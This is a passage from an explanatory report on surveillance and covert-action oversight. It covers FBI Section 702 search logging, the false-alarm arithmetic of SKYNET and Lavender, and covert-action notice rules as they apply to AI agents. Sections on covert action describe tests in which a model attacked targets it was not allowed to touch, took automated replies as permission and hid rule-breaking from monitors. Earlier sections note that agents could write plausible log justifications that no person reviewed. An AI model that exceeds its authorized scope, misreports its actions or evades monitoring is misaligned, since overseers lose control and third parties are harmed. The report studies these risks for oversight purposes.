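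The result depends on the invented numbers. With only 1,000 unlogged searches, a fifth of them unjustified, compliance would be about 97 percent. With 10,000 unlogged searches, 1 percent of them unjustified, it would be about 99 percent, almost the same as the official rate. But if all 10,000 were searches for Americans, a strict auditor would fail every one because the agents had neither recorded a reason nor obtained approval, and compliance would fall to 42 percent. Nobody has published the real number of unlogged searches or how many were unjustified.

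A compliance rate also depends on how strict the rules are. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains that the act widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include information about the international drug trade. A search that would have broken the rules in 2023 could be legal now, so agencies might report higher compliance even if their staff's behavior hasn't changed.

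### What counts as a search when AI does the looking?

AI agents would make counting searches much harder. Suppose an FBI officer asks an agent to find out who supplied a weapons buyer, and it runs 300 searches for Americans along the way. Twenty-five requests like this would add up to more searches than the FBI logged for all of 2025. If a lawyer had to approve each search, the agent would spend most of its time waiting, and the lawyer might start approving them without much thought. If one approval covered the whole job, the FBI would be back to batch jobs, but without the list of names that a lawyer can read in advance.

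A compromise would let the agent search freely for foreigners but make it stop before searching for an American. This would work only if the agent could tell the two apart. In sample checks, Justice Department lawyers found 66 searches for Americans that FBI staff had labeled as searches for non-Americans. One employee relying on outdated guidance had made 37 of them. An AI agent with outdated instructions could repeat that mistake in every office that used it.

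The rules also assume that a person is searching. They require "the person conducting the query" to have a proper purpose and a specific factual basis. But an AI agent's two-hundredth search might be based on something from its previous search that no person had read. When staff picked reasons from a menu, auditors could at least see how little information the reasons gave. An agent could write a different, convincing paragraph in the log for each search, which would make it harder to notice that no person had considered whether the search was justified.

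The NSA has already had a dispute with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court over automated searches. According to the court's 2025 opinion, an NSA system searches Section 702 data for email addresses and other identifiers that the agency is monitoring under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work. That order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the statute does, and the NSA had not confirmed that the searches met the statute's test. When the court asked whether the NSA could suspend the searches, the agency said doing so would "significantly degrade" its intelligence reports. The government later argued that its internal policies kept the searches within the law. The court was not fully convinced and asked for more information, but did not order the NSA to stop.

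AI systems may also find Americans without searching for them. The law defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve unminimized data, meaning data to which the agency has not yet applied its privacy rules. If an officer asks an AI assistant to summarize everything in a foreign target's file, it might report that the target writes most often to a dentist in Ohio and describe their conversations, although the officer never typed the dentist's name. Officers are already allowed to read a target's messages and could notice the dentist that way, but they can read only so many files. An AI system could summarize every file an agency holds and produce notes on thousands of Americans.

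Stored AI summaries could create another loophole. One agency's rules define raw data as information that is in substantially its original form or has been processed only as much as necessary for someone to evaluate it. A lawyer might argue that an AI summary is no longer raw data, so searching a collection of summaries for the dentist's name would not count as a query. This is speculative, and other privacy rules would still apply to the summaries, but the filter case shows that a similar technical distinction can keep searches out of the log.

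Defining a search by its result would be safer. A search would then include any action that singles out a particular American's communications or produces information about that person, whether the user typed a name, clicked on a list or asked for a summary. That definition would have covered the filter from the start.

The main objection to such controls is that they would cover too much and put officers off legitimate work. FBI witnesses told the inspector general that some colleagues already skip searches because the "juice is not worth the squeeze", and several feared that the bureau would miss threats. But most of the burden on officers comes from writing reasons, getting approvals and answering auditors, since software does the logging. Agencies could log everything an AI system retrieves and require a reason and approval only when it finds information about an American. The FBI did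 something similar for several years, when its search system hid Section 702 results about Americans until the user entered a reason.

Automation could also prevent many violations. Fifty of the 68 searches that failed the legal test contained typing errors or were too broad. Software could catch most of these by comparing each search with its approval form. The FBI's internal auditors have developed a training tool that rates proposed searches as low, medium or high risk.

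### Who should hold the logs?

The FBI's software creates its query logs, and the Justice Department lawyers who review them work for the same attorney general as the FBI's director. The court and Congress mostly receive reports about violations, which also depend on agency software. After the NSA moved its compliance reporting to a new system in August 2024, late notices of one kind of incident rose from 63 in one three-month period to 889 in the next. The government said the change had delayed reports but had not prevented them.

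The FBI's internal auditors could not easily replace the Justice Department's. The FBI's audit office has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 the bureau told its staff that it would eliminate the office director's position and move the auditors into another division. Justice Department officials said the office lacked the expertise to take sole responsibility for identifying and reporting violations.

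The Brennan Center concludes that self-policing has failed and that the FBI should need a warrant to read Americans' messages. But officials might not ask for a warrant if they did not consider using a filter or an AI summary to be a search.

An inspector general or the court could also hold live copies of two records that agency staff could not edit. One would list the approved searches, and the other would list everything the database had sent to any person or program. Software could compare them and flag any data about Americans that left the database without an approved search. This might have exposed the FBI's filter within days. But the copies would show whom the government suspects, which would make them a prime target for foreign spies. They would probably have to stay inside the agency's secure buildings, with the overseer controlling access.

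## How does machine learning pick out suspects, and who can find its mistakes?

The FBI's search rules are written for cases where an officer already has somebody in mind, like the engineer in Cleveland. Agencies can also use software to suggest people whom nobody suspected. The public knows about two such systems in some detail, one at the NSA and one in the Israeli army, and only because insiders leaked documents or talked to reporters. Neither the NSA nor the army has published how many of the people its software picked out were innocent.

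### How a classifier learns

Most of these systems are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort cases into groups. Suppose an agency knows the phones of a few men who carry messages for a terrorist group and wants to find other couriers. For each phone, it calculates features, numbers that describe behavior, such as how many calls the phone receives a day or how often it moves between cities. It does the same for a large random group of phones whose owners it assumes are innocent. A training program then searches for combinations of features that separate the couriers from everyone else.

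The NSA used a method called a random forest, which builds many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone receives more calls than it makes. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's phone.

The score measures only how closely a phone resembles those of the known couriers. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the agency treats a phone as suspicious. A lower threshold finds more couriers but flags more innocent people. A low threshold might be defensible if an analyst will only take a second look at the phone's records, but not if soldiers will raid the owner's house.

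### Why most of the people flagged can be innocent

Real targets are so rare that even an accurate classifier can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose a country has 55 million people, 1,000 of them couriers, and a classifier finds half of the couriers while flagging only 0.1 percent of innocent people. It flags 500 couriers and about 55,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 percent of the people on the agency's list are couriers.

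Raising the threshold helps less than one might expect. All the figures in this table are invented, and the second row repeats the example above.

| Share of innocent people flagged | Couriers found, out of 1,000 | People flagged | Share of them who are couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | about 550,800 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 500 | about 55,500 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 200 | about 5,700 | 3.5% |
| 0.001% | 50 | about 600 | 8.3% |

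With the strictest threshold, more than nine in ten of the people flagged are still innocent, and the agency has missed 950 couriers.

A list like this can still be useful. Without the classifier, an analyst picking people at random would have found one courier in every 55,000 tries. On the list of 55,500, she would find one in about 110. But checking every name for 20 minutes would keep about nine analysts busy for a year. If they recognized every courier but wrongly kept one innocent person in twenty, 2,750 innocent people would remain on the list with the 500 couriers.

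### The NSA's courier detector

The Intercept (2015) published two sets of NSA slides, leaked by Edward Snowden, about a program called SKYNET. One set, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dated June 2012, describes an attempt to find couriers for al Qaeda's leaders from phone metadata (records of calls and locations). The NSA scored about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan, using 80 features. The other set gives examples of suspicious behavior, such as only receiving calls, often swapping SIM cards or handsets, and often switching the phone off.

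The NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from. It trained the classifier on six of them and 100,000 random phones, tested whether it could recognize the seventh, and repeated this with each courier left out in turn. At a threshold where it missed half of the couriers, the classifier flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones. The NSA then added phone numbers from its intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent.

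Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) estimates that an error rate of 0.18 percent could mean about 99,000 mislabeled people out of 55 million. An error rate of 0.008 percent would mean about 4,400.

Both rates are uncertain because they rest on small counts. With seven couriers, finding or missing one more changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points, and 0.008 percent of 100,000 phones is eight phones. The phone numbers added from reports are another weakness, because the NSA kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns. The classifier may therefore have partly learned what analysts already found suspicious. Nothing in the slides indicates whether anyone confirmed that the owners were couriers.

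Patrick Ball, a data scientist who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made a harsher criticism, that the NSA's assessment would be worthless if it had tested the classifier on the same records it used for training. However, the slides describe leaving each known courier out of the training data before testing on him, which is a standard way to avoid this problem. Ball's other point, that there were very few known terrorists to train and test on, is harder to answer. Seven couriers who served the same leaders may have behaved alike, so the test could not show whether the classifier would recognize a courier with different habits.

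The NSA also ran the classifier on all 55 million identifiers. Of the 500 that scored highest, 21 were already under surveillance, while a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. This suggests that the scores picked up a real pattern, but the result measures agreement with the NSA's earlier suspicions, which were not limited to couriers. According to The Intercept, the part of the list visible on the slide also included members of Pakistan's spy agency.

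The slides present Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as a success. Among phones that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score was probably his. The slide labels him a member of al Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he "absolutely" denied. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once and received his taped messages, so his job could explain why he traveled and made calls like a courier.

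Zaidan apparently had a watch-list number before SKYNET scored him, so the classifier probably did not cause the government's suspicion, though it may have seemed to confirm it. If he was on the watch list by mistake, the NSA was treating that mistake as evidence that its software was accurate. The slides give no basis for the label, and the NSA declined to explain it.

Defenders reply that the scores were only leads. The slides call the results "preliminary", and in the second presentation a person evaluates and prioritizes the travel reports. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues that SKYNET alone probably did not choose anyone for a drone strike, and that such analysis was more likely one source among several. It sees no particular legal reason to treat the program differently from an informant, who can also be wrong. The important question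 is how much weight officials gave the score.

Phone patterns have helped with real targets, since the CIA used them to track the courier who led it to bin Laden. The best-known evidence against using them is former NSA director Michael Hayden's remark that "we kill people based on metadata". But he was not talking about SKYNET in particular, and no public document ties a SKYNET score to a strike.

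### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using AI software called Lavender to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. UPI (2024) puts the number of alleged targets at 37,000. The magazine's sources, Israeli intelligence officers, put the error rate at about 10 percent. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes their account that early in the war the army did not require officers to check why the software had chosen someone. One source said people served as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five working weeks.

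The NSA's error rate of 0.18 percent and Lavender's 10 percent can't be compared directly, because they have different denominators. The NSA divided its mistakes by all the innocent phones it tested, while Lavender's figure divides them by the number of people marked. Ten percent of the 37,000 people marked is 3,700. Gaza had a little over two million inhabitants, so an agency using the NSA's method could report those same 3,700 mistakes as a false-alarm rate of less than 0.2 percent. An overseer given an error rate needs to ask what it is a percentage of.

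The army rejected the account in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must verify every target independently.

The army and the officers contradict each other about what the software did. Both could be right about human review, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they said people did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

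### Language models

There is much less public evidence about language models, the technology behind chatbots, picking out suspects. In February 2026 American forces bombed a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 175 people, most of them young girls, and much of the press asked whether Anthropic's chatbot Claude was to blame. Baker (2026) argues in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* that language models had nothing to do with the targeting, and blames decisions that people made over many years. Even if he is wrong, the case involves the targeting of a building rather than the selection of a suspect.

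Language models could change this work considerably. The NSA had to collect examples, define features and run tests before it could score anyone. With a language model, an officer could describe in a sentence the sort of person she wants to find and have the model read millions of messages. Agencies could create new classifiers in minutes, and might not test most of them. A model could write out its reasons for each name, which would give a reviewer more to check than a bare score. But a convincing reason may not be the real one, as with log entries written by AI agents. Couriers would be just as rare, so the list could still consist mostly of innocent people.

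### Who could discover an error?

The person flagged is best placed to explain an innocent pattern but, like other surveillance targets, normally never learns of being flagged. Zaidan could respond publicly only because of a leak. Even people who suspect they are targets may fail in court. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports the case of Bilal Abdul Kareem, a New Yorker whose lawyer said the United States had been trying to kill him. A judge dismissed his case after the government argued that the evidence would reveal military secrets.

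The analysts who use the software rarely learn whether it was right. A bank that wrongly blocks a card payment soon hears from the customer. An analyst who watches a flagged phone for a month and hears nothing suspicious cannot tell whether the owner is innocent or careful, especially since the NSA treated low phone use as suspicious in itself. Killing the suspect may not settle the question either. Just Security cites records in which US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown".

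Mistakes can also spread. Under the procedure in the second NSA presentation, analysts were to look for a suspect's common contacts and then do the same with the phones they found, so one wrong flag could lead them to examine an innocent person's friends. Some insiders may object, as Israeli intelligence reservists did when they refused to take part in work they thought wrong, but even an officer with doubts would not know the error rate unless somebody had measured it.

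Overseers mostly see totals, such as the 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025. These totals do not show how many people were targeted by mistake. There are exceptions. Dutch overseers, for example, have reviewed their services' automated analysis itself.

An overseer with access to the list could estimate the number of false alarms with fairly little work. In the example with 55,500 names, a random sample of 500 would contain about five couriers, so investigators who looked closely at the sample would soon notice that most people in it seemed innocent. The classifier also missed 500 couriers, who are too rare among almost 55 million people for random checks to find. The best available check for those misses is to test the software on known cases, as the NSA did with its seven.

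Even after an overseer finds a mistake, it can be hard to tell who made it. Just Security points out that many analysts, operators and agencies contribute to a single drone strike, so it may be unclear where in that process an error became a violation of the law. The engineer who built the classifier, the manager who chose the threshold and the officer who approved the name could each reasonably say they relied on the others.

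### The European limits on self-learning systems

Airline passengers in Europe have more protection than this, at least in law. Under a 2016 EU law, airlines send passenger records for flights into and out of the EU to police units in the member states. Software compares the records with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria", which might single out someone who bought a last-minute ticket with cash on a route that drug smugglers use. An official must check each match.

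The EU could count the software's mistakes because officials check its matches. *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a ruling by the EU's highest court, cites figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people the software identified turned out on review to be wrong matches. No comparable figure is public for SKYNET.

The court upheld the 2016 law but interpreted it narrowly. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a press summary, police units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". The criteria must take account of evidence that points to innocence as well as guilt, and must not discriminate, even indirectly. Officials who review matches need clear and objective standards. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether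 to go to court, and the judge in such a case must be able to examine all the evidence, including how the software operates.

It is unclear how much machine learning the ruling forbids. One could read it as allowing a classifier that engineers train once, check and then leave unchanged, as the NSA could have done with its random forest. But the judges also objected that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, and an unchanging model can be just as opaque. Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), by the legal scholar Janneke Gerards, calls the passage ambiguous and concludes that it seems to permit machine learning only under very strict conditions.

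Gerards also doubts that human review is as strong a safeguard as the judges assumed. Officials have stereotypes too, and it is not at all obvious that they would flag fewer innocent people than an algorithm or explain their choices better. She puts more trust in the ruling's procedural requirements, such as accurate records of how police processed the data and access for courts and supervisors. These requirements would let someone outside the police unit discover a pattern of errors.

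The ruling does not directly stop an intelligence service from running a system like SKYNET on phone records, because it applies to police units that handle passenger records and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Even for passengers, the government may keep the evidence from the person concerned when state security is under threat, though the judge must still be able to see it.

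## Do covert action rules fit operations carried out by AI?

Software like SKYNET and Lavender suggests names, and people decide what to do about them, but an AI agent carrying out a covert action could do harm abroad before anyone reviewed its work. Under American law, a president normally approves a covert action and a few members of Congress hear about it before officers carry it out. An AI agent can disrupt this sequence by doing something partway through that the president never considered.

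### What the law requires

The main rules are in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, which Congress enacted in 1991, five years after the Iran-Contra affair became public. They cover hidden efforts "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", but not traditional military, diplomatic or law enforcement activities, or activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence.

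Before a covert action, the president must issue a finding that it is necessary for identifiable foreign policy goals and important to national security. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part and state whether outsiders, such as a foreign service, will help. In an emergency the president can decide without a written finding, but officials must record the decision immediately and write the finding within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding can't approve anything that has already happened. Agencies can't spend money on a covert action without a finding, and no finding can authorize them to break federal law.

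The president must normally report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the operation starts. The committees can object, but the U.S. Code does not require their approval. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may instead tell only the Gang of Eight, made up of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. A president who gives no advance notice must explain why and inform the committees "in a timely fashion", but the law sets no deadline.

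Observers described early briefings to a few committee leaders as oral and often cursory (Congressional Research Service, 2019). In 2010 Congress required written notice and limited the secrecy of the Gang of Eight procedure. The other committee members must now receive a general description of the finding. Every 180 days, the president must either show the finding to both full committees or give the eight leaders a new written reason for withholding it.

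The president must also notify Congress in writing of any "significant change" to an approved covert action and any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. Of the covert action rules, these are likely to be the hardest to apply to an AI agent.

### An agent that takes a detour

Suppose a finding authorizes the CIA to disrupt one computer network, which a hostile government uses to order parts for its missiles. The CIA gives the job to an AI agent. The agent can't get in directly, but it discovers that an accounting firm in Portugal is connected to the network, so it breaks into the firm's computers and enters the network from there. Nobody had told it to do this or forbidden it.

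Disrupting the network is clearly a covert action. If the agent only read files at the accounting firm, a CIA lawyer might call that part intelligence gathering, which needs no finding. But the agent entered the firm to disrupt the network, so the break-in was probably part of the covert action.

Whether the finding covers the break-in depends on its wording. If it left the means open, the lawyer could argue that the firm was just a way into the missile network. If it allowed the CIA to enter only that network, the CIA did something the president had not approved and couldn't approve afterward. The emergency exception wouldn't help, because it covers decisions the president made in a hurry, and the president made no decision about the firm. The break-in might then count as illegal intelligence activity, and the president must make sure the committees hear about such activity promptly.

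The law requires the president to consider six factors when judging whether an undertaking is significant. At least three seem to apply to the Portuguese break-in. It went beyond the authority in a narrow finding, it risked exposing the CIA's methods if the firm found the intruder, and it could seriously damage relations with an ally. Risk to life would be a fourth if, for example, a hospital relied on the firm's computers. The other two, heavy spending and a separate duty to notify Congress about money, probably don't apply, because AI agents can be very cheap to run.

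A committee would therefore have a good argument that it should have received notice. But the law does not specify how many of the six are enough, and the president makes the judgment. Notice must also normally come before a significant undertaking happens. The AI agent did not ask before going through Portugal. An officer probably would have, which would have given the CIA's lawyers a chance to raise the issue.

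The ban on covert actions "intended to influence United States political processes" has a similar weakness. An AI agent spreading messages to a foreign audience might learn that they reach more people when Americans share them. If no official intended to influence American politics, the ban might not apply.

### How likely is a detour?

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking tests. They had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each five times. In each scenario, the instructions named a target that Astra was allowed to attack, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models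 simulated the results of everything Astra did, so it could not harm anyone. The researchers turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking.

In 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software it was not allowed to target, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

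The researchers then took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often attacked outsiders and added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with such attacks fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49. This suggests that a finding with a precise list of permitted systems could prevent most, but not all, such attacks, provided that the CIA passed the list on to the agent.

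In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 percent of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgment. Astra treated this as permission in 44 percent of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. If the CIA used a similar setup, its log might show that the agent had asked to enter the Portuguese firm and been told to proceed, although no officer had seen the request.

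The 29.2 percent figure does not predict how often agents would exceed their limits in real operations. Souly and colleagues modeled their scenarios on real incidents, including one at AISI, and wrote them to bring out this behavior. They think Astra may sometimes have misbehaved because it recognized the simulation. But some runs ended before the model could finish an attack, so the rate might have been higher with more time. Turning off the filters makes the test less relevant to ordinary customers, but perhaps more relevant to the CIA, which would presumably need a model that does not refuse to hack.

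OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more favorable, reporting that Astra stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond the authorized target, which were 48 percent for Sol and 0 percent for Astra.

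Both sets of results could be accurate, since the tests were different. OpenAI later added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. A committee that heard only the company's 0 percent, or only AISI's 29.2 percent, would be badly misled about the risk.

### Who would know, and how soon?

The officer running the agent would be the first person able to notice the detour, if he read the log. Asking the agent might not be enough, because AISI found that models that cheated in hacking tests did not reliably report breaking the rules when asked. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which human and automated monitors check for signs of trouble.

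The Portuguese firm might discover the break-in, but the CIA would have tried to hide who was responsible. So the committees would normally hear about it only if the officer noticed the detour, a lawyer recognized the legal problem, and the White House considered it significant.

They would also probably hear about it too late to prevent it. In another AISI test, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-defended simulated company network in a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Real operations might take longer, because the test network was small, no human defenders were watching it, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting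 position than AISI had intended. But a single step, such as entering the accounting firm, might take only minutes.

Notifying the committees a few days later would still be useful. They could press the CIA to stop the agent, repair the damage or warn the firm, and they could oppose funding for similar operations. They couldn't have vetoed the detour even with advance notice, but they would lose the chance to talk the president out of it beforehand, which is the main benefit of such notice.

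Speed also weakens the 180-day review of findings that only the Gang of Eight has seen. One agent working nonstop at the median pace of the AISI test could break into about 280 networks between reviews. If the finding covered a whole missile program, each break-in might be too minor to require its own notice, even if together they formed a large campaign.

### The same operation under a military label

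The notice rules change if the military runs the operation. In 2018 Congress amended the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* so that secret military operations in cyberspace count as "traditional military activity". If US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, sent the same agent into the same network, the president would not need to issue a finding.

| Legal label | Who must approve | Who in Congress hears | When |
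|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | The president, in a finding | Both intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | The president or the defense secretary | The armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours afterward |
| Other secret military cyber operation | The president or the defense secretary | The armed services and appropriations committees | At a quarterly briefing |
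| Intelligence gathering | The agency, under its own rules | Both intelligence committees, if the activity is significant | Normally in advance |

An operation can count as sensitive if, for example, officials expect medium or high collateral effects, or see a medium or high chance of political retaliation or unintended detection. GovInfo publishes the full test. Disrupting a hostile government's missile network would probably qualify, so the defense committees would hear about it within two days. But nothing clearly requires that notice to mention the Portuguese firm if the agent did no damage there.

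Operations that only prepare for a later attack may escape the 48-hour rule. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that the rule does not change oversight of certain cyber operations that prepare for conventional military action. The paper predates AI agents that can do this work, and legal scholars seem to have written little since on how notice rules apply when software chooses the steps. Ali's point may matter more now, because an agency could use many agents to prepare access to hundreds of networks, and this work might go unreported until a quarterly briefing.

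There are good reasons for the military exception. Armed forces have always prepared for battle in secret, and a commander under attack can't wait for a finding. The 48-hour deadline is also stricter than "in a timely fashion". The law limits the exception to a list of acceptable purposes, but one of these is carrying out a military plan "as directed by the President or the Secretary", which could cover many operations. Since the two kinds of notice go to different committees, none of them may learn how many networks the government's AI agents have entered in total.

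### Do people stay within their limits any better?

People running covert operations have also gone beyond what Congress allowed, as White House staff did when they kept funding the Contras. The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes a 1986 agreement in which CIA Director William Casey promised to notify the Senate Intelligence Committee before any continuing operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time, even if the shipment didn't need higher approval. Casey reportedly made this promise several months after President Reagan signed the finding that authorized secret missile transfers to Iran.

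AI agents could be easier to restrain than people. The CIA could use software that blocks its agent from any system not on an approved list and records each attempt to reach one. That software would have stopped the agent in the example before it entered the Portuguese firm's systems. An officer could have asked for permission, and the president could have notified Congress before the agent continued. These steps would take hours or days, and the CIA would miss some opportunities as a result.

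An approved list would be hard to write, because officers often won't know in advance how a target connects to the outside world. According to Help Net Security, AISI also warns that such barriers could become less reliable as models get better at escaping them. Still, no software stops a CIA officer who decides to exceed a finding, so even an imperfect barrier could make an AI agent easier to control than a person.

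Casey's promise also suggests a way to make the notice rule less dependent on the president's judgment. Congress could require notice whenever an agent breaks into a system whose owner the finding does not name. The main objection is that large operations might produce hundreds of notices, and the committees would stop reading them. Limiting the rule to systems in allied countries, or to those that civilians depend on, would reduce the number and still cover the Portuguese firm.

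## Who inside an agency can refuse, object or report, and what if AI takes their place?

A covert operation run by officers needs many people to cooperate. A lawyer has to approve it, a technician has to break into the network, and a translator has to read what comes out. Any of them can object, refuse to take part, or tell somebody outside. Some insiders knew about abuses years before a committee or judge did, although most of them kept quiet. If AI systems do the work, fewer people will know enough to object.

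### Lawyers who refused and lawyers who approved

Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly ordered the NSA to monitor some international calls and emails without warrants, and to collect records of Americans' phone calls and internet traffic in bulk. He renewed the order about every 45 days, and the attorney general certified that it was lawful. In a joint 2009 report, five inspectors general criticized the White House for relying on a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, for the first legal opinions. The White House did not let even the NSA's lawyers read them.

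Yoo left in 2003. The lawyers who took over his work found serious mistakes in it and concluded that they could not defend the bulk collection of internet records. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the program. Two senior White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside for his signature, and he refused too. Bush renewed the program anyway, with his own counsel signing in the attorney general's place. Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and several colleagues then prepared to resign, and Bush gave way. The NSA stopped the bulk collection of internet records within weeks.

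The victory lasted only until July 2004, when the government persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to allow the collection under a different law. In 2009 the NSA discovered that almost every record from this internet metadata program included something the court had not authorized. The New York Times reported the hospital visit in January 2006, and Comey gave senators the first detailed public account in 2007.

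Lawyers in the same office had approved torture less than two years before Comey's refusal. In August 2002 they told the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard a prisoner, pouring water over his covered face to make him feel he was drowning. A companion memo argued that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The department's ethics office later accused Yoo, who drafted much of this, and his superior Jay Bybee of professional misconduct. In 2010 a senior official overruled that finding and said they had shown poor judgment.

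Both groups of lawyers worked in secret, with nobody arguing the other side. Comey's group succeeded largely because many senior officials were ready to resign together in an election year, which the White House could not have hidden. A single lawyer who refuses is easier to replace or bypass.

### Inspectors general and the privacy board

Lawyers usually judge an operation from a description of it, while an inspector general can compare the description with what happened. The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, did this for the interrogation program. In 2004 he reported that interrogators had used far more water than the lawyers had approved, and that a CIA officer had threatened a prisoner with a power drill, which nobody had approved. The government kept most of his report secret until 2009. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's own office.

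Inspectors general can read almost any file, question employees and subpoena documents, but they can only recommend changes. The CIA's director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain why to the congressional committees. If an inspector general finds an employee's complaint of an "urgent concern" credible, the head of the agency must pass it to the committees within seven days.

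In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies received a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general judged it urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence followed Justice Department advice and did not send it to Congress. The inspector general could tell the intelligence committees only that a complaint existed, but that was enough for them to demand it, and they received it within weeks. Trump fired the inspector general in April 2020.

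In January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. The Justice Department's inspector general, whose office later reviewed the FBI's searches, kept his job. In September 2025 a federal judge found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and fire them again a month later. Newhouse (2026), in *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate*, reports that senators approved a group of oversight officials in August 2026, several of them to lead agencies that the administration had shrunk or weakened. New inspectors general have the same legal powers as the old ones, but they know that the old ones were fired.

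The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and reviews counterterrorism programs. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's phone-record program had no sound legal basis, and it found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Trump fired its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member. The board needs three members to open new investigations or issue formal reports.

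Two of the three fired board members sued. Judge Reggie Walton, who had cut off the NSA's access to its phone records in 2009, ruled the firings illegal in May 2025, but an appeals court put his order on hold. On November 17, 2026, their lawyer told a panel of that court that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The government argues that the statute nowhere says the president needs a reason to remove a member. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, expects the ruling to affect other agencies too. The board still published its review of Section 702 in 2026, so the firings have not stopped its work altogether.

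### Officers who refuse

Refusing an order can stop an operation if the person who refuses has something the operation needs. The journalist Ronen Bergman describes a young officer in Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, in January 2003. After a suicide bombing in Tel Aviv, commanders planned to bomb a building in Gaza and asked the unit when people would be inside. The officer concluded that the aim was to kill whoever was there, and he withheld the information. The strike did not take place, and the army removed him from his post.

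+972's 2024 article on Lavender also reported that the Israeli army had a program that alerted officers when a target entered his family home. The army disputes much of the article. If the article is right, software now does the step that the officer refused to do.

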